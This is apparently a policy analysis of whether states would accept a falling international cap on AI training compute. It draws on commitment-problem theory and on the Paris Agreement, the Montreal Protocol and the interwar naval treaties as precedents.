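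The timing would also be bad for India. Its data centres had a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 and could reach 10 by 2030, according to ABP Live, which also reports that experts worry the country will host foreign AI systems without building its own. If a cap came into force in 2027 and fell every year, India would be finishing its data centres just as the treaty reduced what it could train in them. India could ask for money in return, but that might not resolve a complaint about its rank among states.

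### Would they be better off without a cap?

The complaint assumes that late entrants would catch up without a treaty, but recent figures give them little reason to expect that. The United States received 60–63% of the world's new AI computing power each year between 2022 and 2024, according to Epoch figures reported by Banyan Hill. Its share rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, leaving about a fifth for everyone else. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect the gigawatt-scale data centres planned in Australia and France to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

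China is struggling to keep up in hardware even with Huawei as its main chip designer, and countries without a comparable company have much worse prospects. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, Epoch estimates that its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

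In the illustrative case, if there were no treaty and all three states tripled their largest runs every year, A could still train with a thousand times as much compute as C after four years. Under the single ceiling, both would have the same limit, and C could reach it with little more than its original hardware, though A would still have its old model and far more chips. This gives a late entrant a strong reason to prefer a single ceiling to equal percentage cuts.

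Late entrants also cannot count on the leaders to keep releasing free models. Bharath Reddy, an Indian policy analyst, writes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* that Chinese officials have discussed with companies whether to restrict overseas access to their most advanced systems. If the treaty's advocates are right about where the race leads, late entrants have much more to fear from the race than from a smaller share of the chips. Scher and colleagues argue that whoever first built and controlled a superintelligence might gain unrivalled economic, military and technological power. If nobody could control it, late entrants would die along with everyone else, without having had a say in building it.

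How much this persuades a government depends on how seriously it takes that danger. A government that doubts the danger may reasonably prefer the race, because a falling share of a fast-growing total can still mean more computing power. The world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a country whose share halved in one year would still end the year with about 65% more computing power. A government that takes the danger seriously has good reason to want a cap, but it could still refuse one that lets Washington and Beijing decide what its researchers may train.

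## Can a state bind itself now to accept a lower limit later?

Even a government that is content with its share of the permitted training has to consider whether its rival will make the later reductions, and whether it will still want to make them itself. Signing a treaty does not settle this, because the treaty records what today's leaders intend. Governments will have to decide next year whether to make next year's reduction, and their incentives may be different by then.

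Economists have developed theories about promises of this kind for governments dealing with their own citizens, and political scientists have done so for rival states that might go to war. Both bodies of theory rest mainly on formal models, and very little of the work is about AI. The models can show what makes a promised reduction hard to believe, but not how often those conditions hold.

### Plans that a government later wants to change

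A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when a government announces it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The government could announce that it will never build dams or levees there, and if people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government will want to protect them. So they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees.

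The government in this story makes a sensible choice at every stage and still gets a result it did not want. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, given what has already happened and that later choices will be made the same way. They show that such a policy is often worse than the plan a government would follow if it could bind itself. By the second period, people have already acted on what they expected the government to do, so it has no reason to consider how those expectations affected their behaviour. Patents raise the same problem, because society gains if everyone may copy an invention once it exists, but inventors who expect this will invent less. The committee that awarded the two economists the 2004 Nobel Prize treated time consistency as the article's key insight.

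A promised reduction in a compute cap works the same way. Suppose two governments announce in 2027 that the cap will fall to a third of its level in 2028. If everyone believes them, much of the benefit comes immediately, because each government restrains its own developers and companies order fewer chips. By 2028 the governments have already had those benefits but still face the burden of making the reduction. Companies that doubted the promise will have built their data centres anyway, much like the houses on the flood plain, which will make the reduction harder to impose.

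If one government skips a reduction, its rival can retaliate by skipping its own. This gives each side a reason to keep its promise that is missing from the flood-plain story. The strength of that reason depends on what a government could gain by moving first.

### Two rivals and nobody to enforce the deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because both know that one of them will later gain by breaking it. Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help, because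 the one who is shot dead cannot retaliate.

Fearon's account of shifting power is closer to the problem of a falling cap. Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have wanted to promise that it would not press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep its word. Fearon thinks the deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He also points out that a declining state may fight because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

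*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition under which such bargains fail. Two parties divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. Both discount the future by a factor δ, so if δ is 0.8, a benefit of 1 next period is worth 0.8 now. The whole stream of benefits is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Party 1 is weak today but will be stronger next period. M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the amounts that parties 1 and 2 can secure from time t onwards by using power, for example by going to war, which destroys some of the benefit.

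To keep party 2 from fighting now, party 1 must offer it at least M₂(t). Party 1 can give up the entire benefit this period, which is worth 1. Its promises about later periods are worth less, because once it is stronger it will never accept less than M₁(t+1). The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If party 2 can get more than that by fighting, the bargain fails. After some rearranging, Powell's condition for failure is:

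δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is what the parties save by not fighting. Bargains fail when power shifts too fast for those savings to compensate.

Suppose δ is 0.8, so B is 5, and fighting destroys a fifth of that total, leaving 4 for the winner. If party 1 has a one-in-four chance of winning today, it can expect 1 from fighting and party 2 can expect 3. Peace preserves the remaining 1. If party 1's chance rises to one half next period, the left side of the condition is 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so a bargain is possible. If its chance rises to three quarters, the left side is 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4, which is more than 1, so no bargain will hold. In that case party 1 can credibly offer at most 2.6, while party 2 can expect 3 by fighting now.

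Using power does not have to mean war. Powell applies the same reasoning to coups and to domestic political disputes, and it could also describe a state that leaves a treaty to race for a decisive lead in AI. In the earlier illustrative case, suppose State B uses the years under a single ceiling to build up its own chip industry. It could later race from a much stronger position, and it might demand a higher cap as the price of staying. If State A, which starts ahead, expects this, it may prefer to race while its lead is still large. B could promise never to use its new strength this way, but A would have little reason to believe it. (A rising state can sometimes save the bargain by limiting its own sources of strength, which is one of several ways to make a promise more believable.)

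A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to war itself. It claims that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. If that is right, a failed bargain over a cap could lead to war, not just a return to unrestricted training.

Lowering the limit in small steps may not prevent war. Powell's condition compares one period with the next, but Krainin (2015) shows that slow, persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. A government that looks five years ahead will consider where the whole series of reductions leaves it, even if no single reduction looks dangerous. Small steps do avoid war in another of Fearon's models, which Powell describes. In it, two states bargain over territory that also gives its owner military strength, and they never fight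 so long as a small transfer of land changes the odds of victory only slightly.

### How an agreement can unravel

The following example uses invented numbers. Two states agree on a cap that falls once per period. Cooperation is worth 1 per period to each state, and both have a discount factor of 0.8. A state that cheats gets a one-time gain, but its rival then stops cooperating for good. The cheating state loses all later benefits, which are worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4. A state therefore complies as long as its gain from cheating is no more than 4.

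Suppose the gain is 2 under the starting cap and grows by a factor of 1.3 at each reduction.

| Step | Cap in force | Gain from cheating | Value of continued cooperation | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting cap | 2.0 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | After one reduction | 2.6 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | After two reductions | 3.4 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | After three reductions | 4.4 | 4 | No |

The gain from breaking out could grow because states keep adding chips and improving their algorithms while the treaty is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models this for a pause in AI development. During the pause, the gap between the two countries' best models stays the same, but both countries gain computing power, so either could close or widen the gap faster by breaking out. Gan contrasts this with the shifts in Powell's article. An outside observer who compared only the two countries' best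 models would not see the danger growing.

If both governments reasoned ahead, they would not keep the agreement for even one period, although the table suggests it lasts for three steps. The figure of 4 assumes that cooperation goes on forever, and both governments can work out that it will not. If they know it will end at step 4, a state at step 3 has no future benefits to protect and can gain 3.4 by cheating, so cooperation ends at step 3. At step 2 the states can foresee this, so they have nothing to lose by cheating then, and the same is true at step 1.

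Fear of the rival drives this result more than impatience. A state that was sure its rival would keep complying would do better to wait before cheating. The gain from cheating grows by a factor of 1.3 each period and is discounted by a factor of 0.8, so waiting one period makes it worth about 4% more (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), and the state also collects the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. It hurries only because the rival may be planning to cheat first. Greater patience would delay the point at which cheating becomes the better choice, but would not remove it. With a discount factor of 0.9, continued cooperation would be worth 9 and that point would come at step 7.

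*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies a similar test to AI agreements in general. An agreement is stable while the expected advantage from defecting is smaller than the security lost when the agreement collapses. A simple model in the paper suggests that agreements would hold if quick detection limited a defector's chance of winning to 75% or less, the parties put the risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10% or more, and they saw victory as less than 1.5 times better than the existing balance of power.

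A rough calculation shows that those figures leave only a small margin. Suppose the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Defecting at the limits is then worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. If the chance of winning were 60% instead of 75%, it would be worth only 0.81. So if each year of chip-building improved a defector's chances, an agreement could pass the test comfortably when signed and fail it a few years later.

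### Would cheating really become more tempting?

The unravelling argument depends on several assumptions, and the easiest to question is the known end date. Kydland and Prescott note that this kind of backward reasoning needs a final period to start from. If the parties cannot name one, cooperation may last. Uncertainty about the date is not enough, though, because if both governments are sure that cheating will pay by step 10 at the latest, they can reason back from that step. Avoiding this requires that, in every period, there is a reasonable chance that cooperation will still be worthwhile in the next. For example, the gain from cheating might level off at 3, or the treaty might stop the reductions at a stated floor.

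The parties could also renegotiate. In the example, they could cancel the third reduction and stay at the step 3 cap, where cheating gains only 3.4. If both expected this from the start, and the gain stayed at 3.4, the agreement would not unravel. But they would save the treaty by giving up the reductions that were supposed to keep it effective. A government that knows the schedule can change can also threaten to leave unless its rival agrees to a delay.

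Renegotiation also weakens the punishment for cheating. A state that has been cheated may prefer to restart the agreement and keep some of its benefits, especially if the alternative is a dangerous race. If the cheat expects to be forgiven, it has less than 4 to lose. The punishment may also fail because a state that wins a decisive advantage no longer needs its rival's cooperation, as with Fearon's gunslingers. In Gan's model, nobody can punish a country after a successful breakout.

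But cooperation may also become more valuable over time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that abandons it then loses more security. If the benefit in the example grew by 10% each period while the gain from cheating still grew by 30%, complying would be the better choice until step 9.

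The most important assumption is that the gain from cheating rises as the cap falls. A lower cap might instead reduce the gain, because if lawful models become weaker, a cheating state has further to go before it reaches a decisive capability, and its rival has longer to respond. If each reduction cut the gain by a tenth, the gain would fall from 2 to 1.8 and then to about 1.6, and complying would always be better than cheating.

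Gan's results give some support to this hope. In one version of the model, the two countries are equally capable and have equal computing power. If a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress, the countries cannot sustain any agreement. If it takes twelve months, cooperation can last until a little after month 12, and if it takes eighteen, until nearly month 23. Gan chose the inputs for illustration and does not offer these dates as forecasts, but they suggest that agreements last longer when the decisive capability is further away.

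A cap that falls only as fast as efficiency rises doesn't set back a state that cheats. That state would start from the same place, with more chips and better algorithms, and State A could start from further ahead by using its pre-treaty model to speed up research. To set a cheating state back, the parties would have to make steeper cuts and probably also restrict the old models.

Even then, the two leaders would also have to worry about other states. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more actors can violate an agreement and enforcement becomes harder. The United States and China might trust each other to keep to a low cap and still doubt that they could stop a third country from exceeding it.

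### A promise made by the last government

The states in Fearon's model have fixed motives and understand each other perfectly. Real governments change, and a new leader may dislike the treaty even if the balance of power has not shifted. This is a separate reason to doubt that a state will keep its commitment.

Suppose that, in the unravelling example, there is a one-in-ten chance each period that a new government in one of the two states will abandon the agreement. The effective discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the value of continued cooperation falls from 4 to about 2.57. Cheating is then worth more than complying at the first reduction, when the gain from cheating reaches 2.6. If both states carry the same risk independently, cooperation is worth only 1.84, which is less than the starting gain from cheating of 2, so the agreement would fail before any reduction.

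The agreement lasts only if every successive government complies. A new government might like the treaty more than the old one did, but if the old one had broken it and the rival had already gone back to training larger models, the new one could not easily undo the damage.

The doubt can also begin well before a new government takes office. Kydland and Prescott observe that a change of administration immediately changes what people expect of future policy, and so what they do now. If a leading American presidential candidate promised to scrap the cap, Beijing could start preparing before the inauguration, and American companies might order chips in the hope that the cap would go. An unpopular treaty could therefore begin to weaken during an election campaign, while the government that signed it was still complying in full.

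Powell gives several reasons that parties cannot commit to future bargains, including that one Congress cannot bind another. He also shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would improve its chances of staying in office. Similarly, a president might end an unpopular compute cap if voters would reward the decision, even if the country would be safer under the treaty.

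Leaders can partly constrain their successors, but sometimes in ways that work against the treaty. Powell cites work by economists on parties that run up excessive debt so that their opponents will be less willing to spend once in office. An administration that disliked the cap could do something similar by approving many new data centres in its last year. The next president could still carry out the reduction, but would have to tell the owners that they could not use their new chips for the training runs they had planned.

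## Have environmental agreements that were built to tighten done so?

Two environmental treaties designed to tighten over time have done so at different speeds. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set out to halve the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and within five years its parties had agreed to give them up almost entirely. The Paris Agreement of 2015 asks every government for a stronger promise on greenhouse gases every five years, but those promises have improved much more slowly. The treaties differ in their rules, which a compute cap could copy, but they also deal with very different substances.

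### Paris: each government sets its own target

The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* relies on pledge and review, a system in which each state sets its own target and faces pressure to raise it through periodic reviews. Article 4 requires each party to prepare successive pledges "that it intends to achieve" and to pursue domestic measures towards them. New pledges are due every five years, and under Article 4.3 each one "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Two years before each round, the parties complete a global stocktake, a joint review of how far their efforts fall short. The first ended in 2023 and the next is due in 2028.

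*Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, a law-journal article, describes the treaty's duties on emissions as binding obligations of conduct. This means roughly that a government must file a pledge and try to keep it, but is not obliged to hit a target. Parties "shall" prepare pledges, but the treaty uses the weaker "will" for making each pledge go further than the last, and no institution can reject one that doesn't.

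Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world would warm by 2100 if governments kept their pledges, and how much if they only continued their present policies. The Paris Agreement's goal is to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C.

| UNEP's projection | If governments keep their pledges | Under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| When the parties adopted the agreement, 2015 | 3–3.5°C | |
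| After the 2020–21 round (2024 report) | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| Partway through the 2025 round (2025 report) | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| With most 2025-round pledges filed (2026 report) | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

Most of the improvement came before 2025. The latest round of pledges at first seemed to lower projected warming by another 0.3°C, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributed a third of that to changes in method and warned that the American withdrawal would cancel about another 0.1°C. A year later the projection was back at 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 report, blamed the withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). The newest pledges have therefore improved on the 2024 projection by between zero and 0.2°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global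 Update* (2026), from a separate research group, similarly finds that climate action as a whole has stalled for five years.

A new round of climate pledges can be weaker than the one before it. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026) converts each round into a yearly change in carbon dioxide emissions from energy. The 2016 pledges implied growth of 0.6% a year. The revised pledges made around the 2021 Glasgow summit implied a fall of about 1% a year. The newest imply growth of 0.4% a year, or a fall of 0.3% if governments also meet their conditional targets. Some of this reversal comes from the United States leaving, because the agency no longer counts its pledge.

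Governments have also been late to file new pledges. The deadline was February 2025, and the secretariat then extended it to 30 September. By then, only 64 parties had submitted or announced a pledge, and 60 of those pledges included a target for cutting emissions by 2035, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”*. The count reached 167 by 18 November 2026.

A government can submit its climate plan on time without tightening anything soon. It can leave its 2030 target alone and add a new one for 2035, when a different government will probably be in office. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that Mexico is the only member of the G20 group of large economies whose latest plan strengthens its 2030 target. A government can also promise smaller emissions cuts than it already expects to make. This happens often enough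 that Climate Action Tracker has a rule for it. When a country's target is weaker than its projected emissions under existing policies, the group ignores the target and uses the projection.

Where pledges do ask for more than current policies, governments have made little progress in closing the gap. The difference between the two columns in the table looks smaller in 2026 than in 2025, but Mail & Guardian explains that this is largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge with the country's current policies. Even if governments fully delivered the new pledges, emissions would fall by only 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted on the environmental blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Limiting the overshoot of 1.5°C to the lowest level UNEP still considers possible would require a 45% cut.

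### How much of the progress belongs to the pledges?

Governments give the Paris Agreement a good deal of credit. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November climate summit in Turkey, says the agreement "is working" and contrasts the current projection of 2.6°C of warming with earlier projections of more than 4°C. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) reports that about 90% of parties told the secretariat the first stocktake had informed their new pledges. That is easy for a government to report, and the new pledges barely changed the outlook.

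Cheaper technology must account for some of the improvement. Since 2015, solar capacity has grown seven times faster than in UNEP's scenarios from that year, and renewable electricity as a whole three times faster. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades before the Paris summit, thanks partly to German subsidies and Chinese factories, and a government that wants cheap power may now install them even if it doesn't care about its pledge.

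Policy has also helped cut emissions. UNEP's 2026 report draws on more than 220 evaluations, in which measures aimed at the electricity sector cut emissions by 9% on average, and carbon taxes and trading schemes cut them by 5–13%. These studies compare places or periods with and without a given policy, so they are decent evidence that climate policies work, but they cannot show that governments adopted those policies because of the Paris Agreement. There is no record of the same decade without the treaty to compare against, so any estimate of how much pledges and technology each contributed is partly a guess.

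For a compute cap, this uncertainty matters less than whether technological progress helps or undermines the agreement. Cheaper solar panels make it easier to burn less coal, so countries may still fulfil a weak climate pledge. But better algorithms and cheaper chips make dangerous AI models easier to build, so a weak pledge to limit compute becomes less effective every year.

Suppose the states in the illustrative case adopted the Paris system and each promised to halve its training limit every five years, which would count as progression. If efficiency triples every year, it rises 243-fold in five years, so a run at the halved limit would then be equivalent to about 120 runs at the old limit today. Even a 99% cut would leave the permitted models stronger than before. To keep them from getting stronger, each government would have to volunteer a cut of more than 99.5% in every round, and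 no climate pledge has come close to that.

### Montreal: tightening without a new treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1987 the industrial countries agreed to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut them to four-fifths of that level, and to half of it from mid-1998.

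The negotiators made that last step automatic. Under the original *Montreal Protocol*, the 50% cut would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. A government that opposed the cut therefore needed a large coalition to stop it. Under Miotti's draft compute treaty, by contrast, the threshold stays where it is unless the parties agree to change it.

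Article 2(9) of the protocol lets the parties tighten controls beyond the original schedule. Expert panels review the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years. A proposal to tighten an existing control must reach the parties six months before they meet, and they must try to agree by consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. The article, quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes the decision binding on all parties, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice goes out. No parliament has to ratify it. In practice the parties have made their adjustments by consensus, though a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to block agreement.

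They used the procedure almost at once.

| Decision | CFC limits for industrial countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, complete phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, complete phase-out from 1996 |

The parties agreed to the London *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) on 29 June, and the new limits took effect on 7 March 1991. Adding other chemicals to the treaty at the same meeting required an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, and this one did not enter into force until August 1992. The parties have also tightened their controls on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are replacements for CFCs that do less damage to ozone. They had capped HCFCs using a formula that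 included 3.1% of a country's earlier CFC use. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered that figure to 2.8% in 1995.

Developing countries that used little of these chemicals received a ten-year delay. They had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed in London to help pay for the change. While it was exempt, China overtook the industrial countries to become the world's largest CFC producer. This did little lasting harm, because the industrial countries did not want to stay ahead in making refrigerants.

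The protocol also used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Article 4 required parties to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. Parties also had to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

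The most recent large extension is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies had adopted HFCs because these chemicals do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Industrial countries are to cut them by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80–85% in the 2040s. Because HFCs were new to the treaty, each state had to ratify the change. The amendment entered into force in 2019. China accepted it in 2021, and the United States ratified it in 2022, six years after negotiations ended.

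### Why did the parties keep tightening?

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade measures, arguing that they changed what each country gained by joining. An outsider loses little trade when few countries belong, but once most large markets are inside, staying out costs more than complying. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries a stronger reason to join. The threat to restrict trade was also believable because carrying it out protected the parties' own industries. If they had kept trading freely, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

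Other economists doubt that the treaty changed much in its first years. Murdoch and Sandler, in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s fitted a model in which each country followed its own interest. On their account, the protocol may have formalized what governments were already prepared to do. This explains the first modest limits well but is less convincing for the complete phase-outs of 1990 and 1992, which went far beyond the 1987 text.

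Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, emphasizes American self-interest in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He cites official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. The country would still have gained about $1.4 trillion if it had made the same cuts alone, so it did not need to trust other governments to make theirs. Sunstein's argument fits fairly well with Barrett's, since self-interest can explain why the United States led and trade can explain why smaller and poorer countries followed.

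The chemical industry also helped. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. CFCs were a small part of its business, and it had the laboratories to develop replacements that would sell for more. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont announced that it would stop making them, which gave it good reason to want its competitors to stop too. The 1987 limits helped bring about the substitutes because companies could now expect a market for them, and progress on substitutes then made the next reduction easier to accept. Because there is only one Montreal Protocol to study, nobody can say precisely how much each of these causes contributed.

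### Would AI compute behave like CFCs?

Advanced chips are most like CFCs in that few companies produce them, even fewer than produced CFCs. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore monitor and restrict the supply under a treaty. But AI chips are Nvidia's main business, and it has no safer product to sell in their place, whereas DuPont could do without CFCs.

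Trade restrictions would also work on most countries. India or Brazil would find it very hard to build a large cluster if the parties refused to sell them chips, and the draft by Scher and colleagues relies on that. The threat is much weaker against the two states that matter most, China and the United States. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less to take away, although it could offer to lift the restrictions. The United States also has the leading chip designer. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle cut off American companies, but both depend on the United States for their defence and would be unlikely to try.

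Substitutes are a harder problem. Nobody wanted CFCs for their effect on ozone, so a refrigerator with a different coolant can keep food cold without damaging the ozone layer. With AI, the capability a government wants for its army and economy is often the same one the treaty is meant to prevent. Developers do have substitutes for training compute, such as better algorithms, but these recreate the danger. HFCs, which replaced CFCs, also caused harm, but they added to global warming rather than to the ozone loss they were meant to solve.

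Each substitute would also need new rules. Lowering the number of operations in a training cap is like the changes Montreal's parties can make by adjustment. Extending the treaty to the computation a finished model uses, or to research on algorithms, would be more like the Kigali Amendment, which took six years, a very long time in AI. Even an adjustment might be too slow, because it requires six months' notice and then a six-month wait. In that year, a fixed cap would loosen threefold at the rate assumed in the illustrative case. Parties to an AI treaty could set shorter periods, or include a schedule of cuts that takes effect unless they vote to stop it, as Montreal's parties did with the 50% cut in 1987.

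The Montreal Protocol's voting rule would be hard to apply to AI computing power. Under the 1987 text, a majority for tightening also had to represent at least half of all consumption. If negotiators weighted votes by computing power, the United States, with an estimated 72% of the world's AI compute, could block any reduction alone, while China, with about 10%, could not. The London Amendment, in the text published by UNEP, replaced that test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. Under that rule, the United States or China could lose a vote on its own training limit. Industrial countries accepted that risk for refrigerants. The MIRI draft removes the risk by requiring consensus, but this lets either government block every later reduction.

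Whether a limit meets Sunstein's condition, that a country gains even if it acts alone, depends on what that country's government believes. A government that thought its own companies were about to build something that could kill everyone would expect to gain by stopping them, whatever its rival did. One that thought the risk was small, or depended mostly on who built it first, would see only the lead it would give up. Scientists moved governments from doubt to agreement on ozone within a few years by measuring a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but no comparable measurement exists for the danger from a model that nobody has trained yet.

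Cheating on CFCs also did limited harm. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The likely motive was to make insulating foam more cheaply. Other governments complained, China tightened its enforcement, and emissions fell again. The parties took about six years to notice but could still correct the problem, because nobody had gained power over them in the meantime.

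## What happened when rival powers agreed to limit arms in stages?

Arms treaties are a closer precedent for a compute cap than the ozone treaty is, because governments that limit weapons have to worry that a cheat will gain power over them. The naval powers limited their battleships in 1922 and extended the limits in 1930, but Japan refused to renew them and the system ended in 1936. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that cut their nuclear forces in three timed phases. They completed all three, but the next treaty negotiated between Washington and Moscow never took effect.

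### Five, five and three

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922, at a conference in Washington, they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, separately, of aircraft carriers.

| Navy | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the American total |
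|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

The treaty set the capital ship totals of the three largest navies in the ratio 5:5:3. It also limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and stopped nearly all battleship construction for ten years. After the initial scrapping, it required no further cuts to the totals. It is therefore evidence about whether a state will keep renewing an unequal limit, but only indirect evidence about whether a state will accept yearly reductions.

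Japan had wanted 70% of the American total rather than 60%. The difference was only 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size, but Japanese planners assumed that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would need an advantage of about 50% to win. The American advantage would be 43% if Japan had 70%, and 67% if it had 60%. Ferris (2015), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, writes that naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide a war.

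The American negotiators knew how far Japan would give way. Herbert Yardley ran a code-breaking bureau, the Black Chamber, for the State Department and the army. According to the U.S. Army, his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months and learned the lowest ratio that Japan would accept. The Americans held out, and Japan came down to 60% in return for a freeze on new American and British fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

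Ferris doubts that the code-breaking decided the result. The United States and Britain both wanted 5:5:3 and could bargain from strength, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit without access to the telegrams. But the code-breaking did harm later, when Yardley's 1931 book about it told Japanese readers that the Americans had seen their delegates' instructions. A treaty that gives one side only its minimum also becomes unacceptable to that side if its next government wants even slightly more. American and Chinese spies would presumably try to find out the other country's minimum terms for a compute cap, and the side that succeeded might get better terms but a treaty that didn't last as long.

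Japan did rather well under the treaty in terms of ships. Ferris notes that it scrapped far fewer than Britain or the United States, and that as the weakest of the three it would have fallen much further behind if all of them had kept building. The United States gave up the most. Japanese officers still resented the treaty, so a state's objection to a limit may have little to do with how much it has to give up.

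### The London extension and the revolt against it

The powers were due to start replacing their old battleships in 1931, at great expense. In London in 1930, the three largest naval powers postponed this until 1936 and agreed that Britain would scrap five more capital ships, the United States three and Japan one. They also extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller warships, which the first treaty had barely limited.

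Japan again asked for 70% of American strength. The negotiators settled on 18 heavy cruisers for the United States and 12 for Japan, but the Americans promised not to start building their last three until the treaty was about to end. This gave Japan nearly 70% of American strength in smaller warships while the treaty lasted. The compromise let both governments claim success, but it also meant that Japan's position was due to get worse just as the treaty came up for renewal.

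The Japanese delegation was badly split. Its civilian and naval members hid their plans from each other and reported to Tokyo in separate codes, while navy code-breakers at home read the diplomats' messages. When navy ministry officers learned of the compromise, they started a press campaign against it. British code-breakers were reading both sets of telegrams, and Ferris writes that for several weeks the British understood the two factions better than either understood the other. The British Foreign Office concluded that the Japanese navy ministry had little power in the government or with the public.

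Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, accepted the London Naval Treaty of 1930 and got it ratified. But Admiral Kanji Kato, the chief of the naval staff, resigned in protest, and opponents accused the government of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died the following year. In May 1932 young naval officers, whose grievances included the London treaty, killed another prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai. The navy minister then made the leading admirals who had supported the naval treaties retire.

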